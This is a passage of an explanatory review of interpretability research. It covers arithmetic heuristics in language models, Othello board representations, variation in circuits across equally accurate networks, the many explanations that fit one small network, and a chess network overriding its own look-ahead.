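Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the problem. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties of a single number, such as whether it is even. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they put it ahead of the other numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

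The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a type of pattern they had defined. To check that these patterns mattered, they switched off the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by 29% on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In a second test, switching off the neurons whose patterns fitted a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose patterns did not fit.

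On average, more neurons were relevant to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of relevant neurons did not cause its mistakes. But on the problems it got wrong, these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support, in some cases because they failed to respond to problems that fitted their pattern.

In the networks trained on modular addition, each frequency is also a rough clue that cannot identify the answer by itself. But a frequency applies to every pair of numbers through one formula, whereas a neuron for results between 150 and 180 does not help when the result is 400. A network that relies on such neurons needs enough of them to cover each range, and it may get a problem wrong where the coverage is weak.

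Nikankin and colleagues point out that people defined the patterns, so the analysis may have missed less familiar ones, as happened with modular multiplication. The models also read each number as a single symbol, which makes it hard for them to add column by column as children do. The results therefore provide little evidence about models that process digits separately or write out their calculations.

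### What a network knows about an Othello board

Researchers disagree in a similar way about networks trained on Othello. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) describe a network that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. Li and colleagues could nevertheless recover the board from the network's activations with a non-linear probe, and Nanda and colleagues later did so with a linear one. Karvonen and colleagues infer that the network has an internal model of the board, because it predicts legal moves very well and there are far too many possible games to memorise.

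However, Nikankin and colleagues cite another analysis, which concluded that the network predicts legal moves using many heuristics. The two views conflict only if "a model of the board" means that the network follows the general rule by which discs change colour. If the phrase means only that the network keeps a record of the position, the network could build that record from many narrow rules about particular squares and sequences of moves.

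A probe cannot settle which view is right, because it shows only that the network contains the record. An interchange intervention could show whether the network uses it. If it does, changing the recorded colour of one disc should change the predicted moves to those that are legal on the altered board. Even then, heuristics might produce the record, and researchers would have to examine how the network computes it to rule that out. The Othello transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained often confused boards with the same legal moves. This fits the heuristic view somewhat better, but theirs was a different network.

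### Equal accuracy from different circuits

A circuit is a set of components that carries out a particular computation. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026; a different He from the one behind the grokking study) measured how much circuits vary between equally accurate networks. The researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks to read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

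The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units that carried the answer in each network. They replaced the activations of a set of units with those from a donor string and counted how often the network then gave the correct answer for the donor. A set qualified if this happened more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

Language models varied in the same way. One task was to complete a sentence such as "Tom and Ann were at home, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Ann". In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the smallest qualifying set had three attention heads, the components that copy information from one position in a text to another. In five other models with the same design, the smallest set had only two. All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate.

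The circuit can change during training while accuracy stays high. He and colleagues followed one training run of a small language model, Pythia-160m, on the same task. The model's accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training. Over that period, the share of prompts on which the best single head was enough to produce the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest sufficient set of heads they found grew from one to as many as five, and changed size twelve times.

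These results show that equally accurate networks can compute their answers with different components, but different circuits can still implement the same rule. For example, one recurrent network might store "odd" or "even" in two units and another might store it across three, while both switch the stored value whenever they read a 1. The circuit sizes also depend on the 90% threshold. If the best pair of units succeeds 91% of the time in one network and 89% in another, the first has a circuit of two and the second needs at least three, although the networks may be almost identical.

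### Several explanations for one network

Evidence from inside a network has the same weakness as a test score, because more than one explanation can fit it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs (1 if they differ). The network was small enough to check every possible circuit.

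One study of a neural network found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logical operations, such as AND and OR, in about 536 ways that all fit the activations. The researchers also started from two different procedures for computing XOR and looked for places in the network where every interchange intervention had the effect expected from the procedure. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each procedure.

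When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations they found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. When they started from procedures, they found exactly one match for fewer than 2% of the networks. Several explanations could be equally simple, so choosing the simplest did not reliably leave only one.

XOR has only four possible inputs (although the researchers added some noise to them), so an explanation has few cases to account for. A task with more structure may allow fewer explanations. When the same network had to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. But the problem is not confined to XOR. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

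This objection seriously weakens any claim to have found the one true procedure inside a network, but it matters less for deciding whether the network learned a rule or a shortcut. All the explanations of the XOR network describe ways of computing XOR. In the palindrome task, researchers may not be able to tell in what order a network compares the pairs of letters, or which neurons hold the results. But if swapping in information about the middle pair reliably reverses the answer, the network cannot be checking only the outer pair.

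Targeted interventions can rule out some explanations without determining which of the rest is correct. Their results are most convincing when the claim is narrow. He et al. point out that finding one set of three attention heads that carries an answer is enough to show that such a set exists, but showing that no smaller set carries it requires testing every head individually and every pair.

Researchers can also test whether two networks work in the same way without describing what that way is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task, then compare internal activations. They count two networks as having the same interpretation if each resembles the other about as closely as it resembles its own variants. The score runs from 0, when the networks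 can always be told apart by their activations, to 1, when they never can.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They made 100 transformers for each procedure, so they knew which one each network used. Four procedures sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate. The method gave higher scores to networks that shared a procedure than to networks that didn't. It also picked up the broader similarity among procedures that sort, with an average score of 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

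On the task of completing sentences with the right name, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, to make the variants, researchers must already know which parts of a network do not matter, and Méloux and colleagues found that many different circuits can be sufficient. The method rules out some explanations but still depends on an earlier choice of circuit.

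### A good procedure that the network overrides

Even when researchers correctly identify a procedure inside a network, that procedure may not determine the network's answer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. Jenner and colleagues had found in 2024 that this network represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one. Leela normally combines the network with a separate search through possible moves, but Sandmann and colleagues mostly tested the network without the search.

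Researchers worked out which move a chess network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles with one clearly best move, the network would have chosen that move at an intermediate layer but chose a different one at the end. The researchers collected 8,648 of these, which they call "forgotten puzzles". In 87.3% of them, the right line of play involved giving up material. The network usually replaced the right move with a quieter one.

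The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. Probes could identify the player's next move after the current one with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. The researchers then cut a connection that carries information about that later move back to the current one. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, this changed the right move's score more than cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same attention head. In one puzzle, it reduced the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the network was using the result of its look-ahead, but something else outweighed it.

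Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network favored safe play, because its later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. When they adjusted the activations to reduce the weight given to threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the best setting solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

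This supports their explanation, but with the adjustment the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, so the adjustment did more than remove an obstacle. A more aggressive style probably helps with chess puzzles in general, since many of them reward a sacrifice. The researchers do not know exactly how the network produces its preference for safety.

They also checked whether training had taught the network to play the wrong moves. The network learns to imitate the results of Leela's search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. It favoured the right move in 99.4% of them, so training on those positions would have taught the network to play it. The network probably wrongly played safe in these puzzles because it had learned to do so from ordinary games, where safe moves are usually sensible and positions like these are rare.
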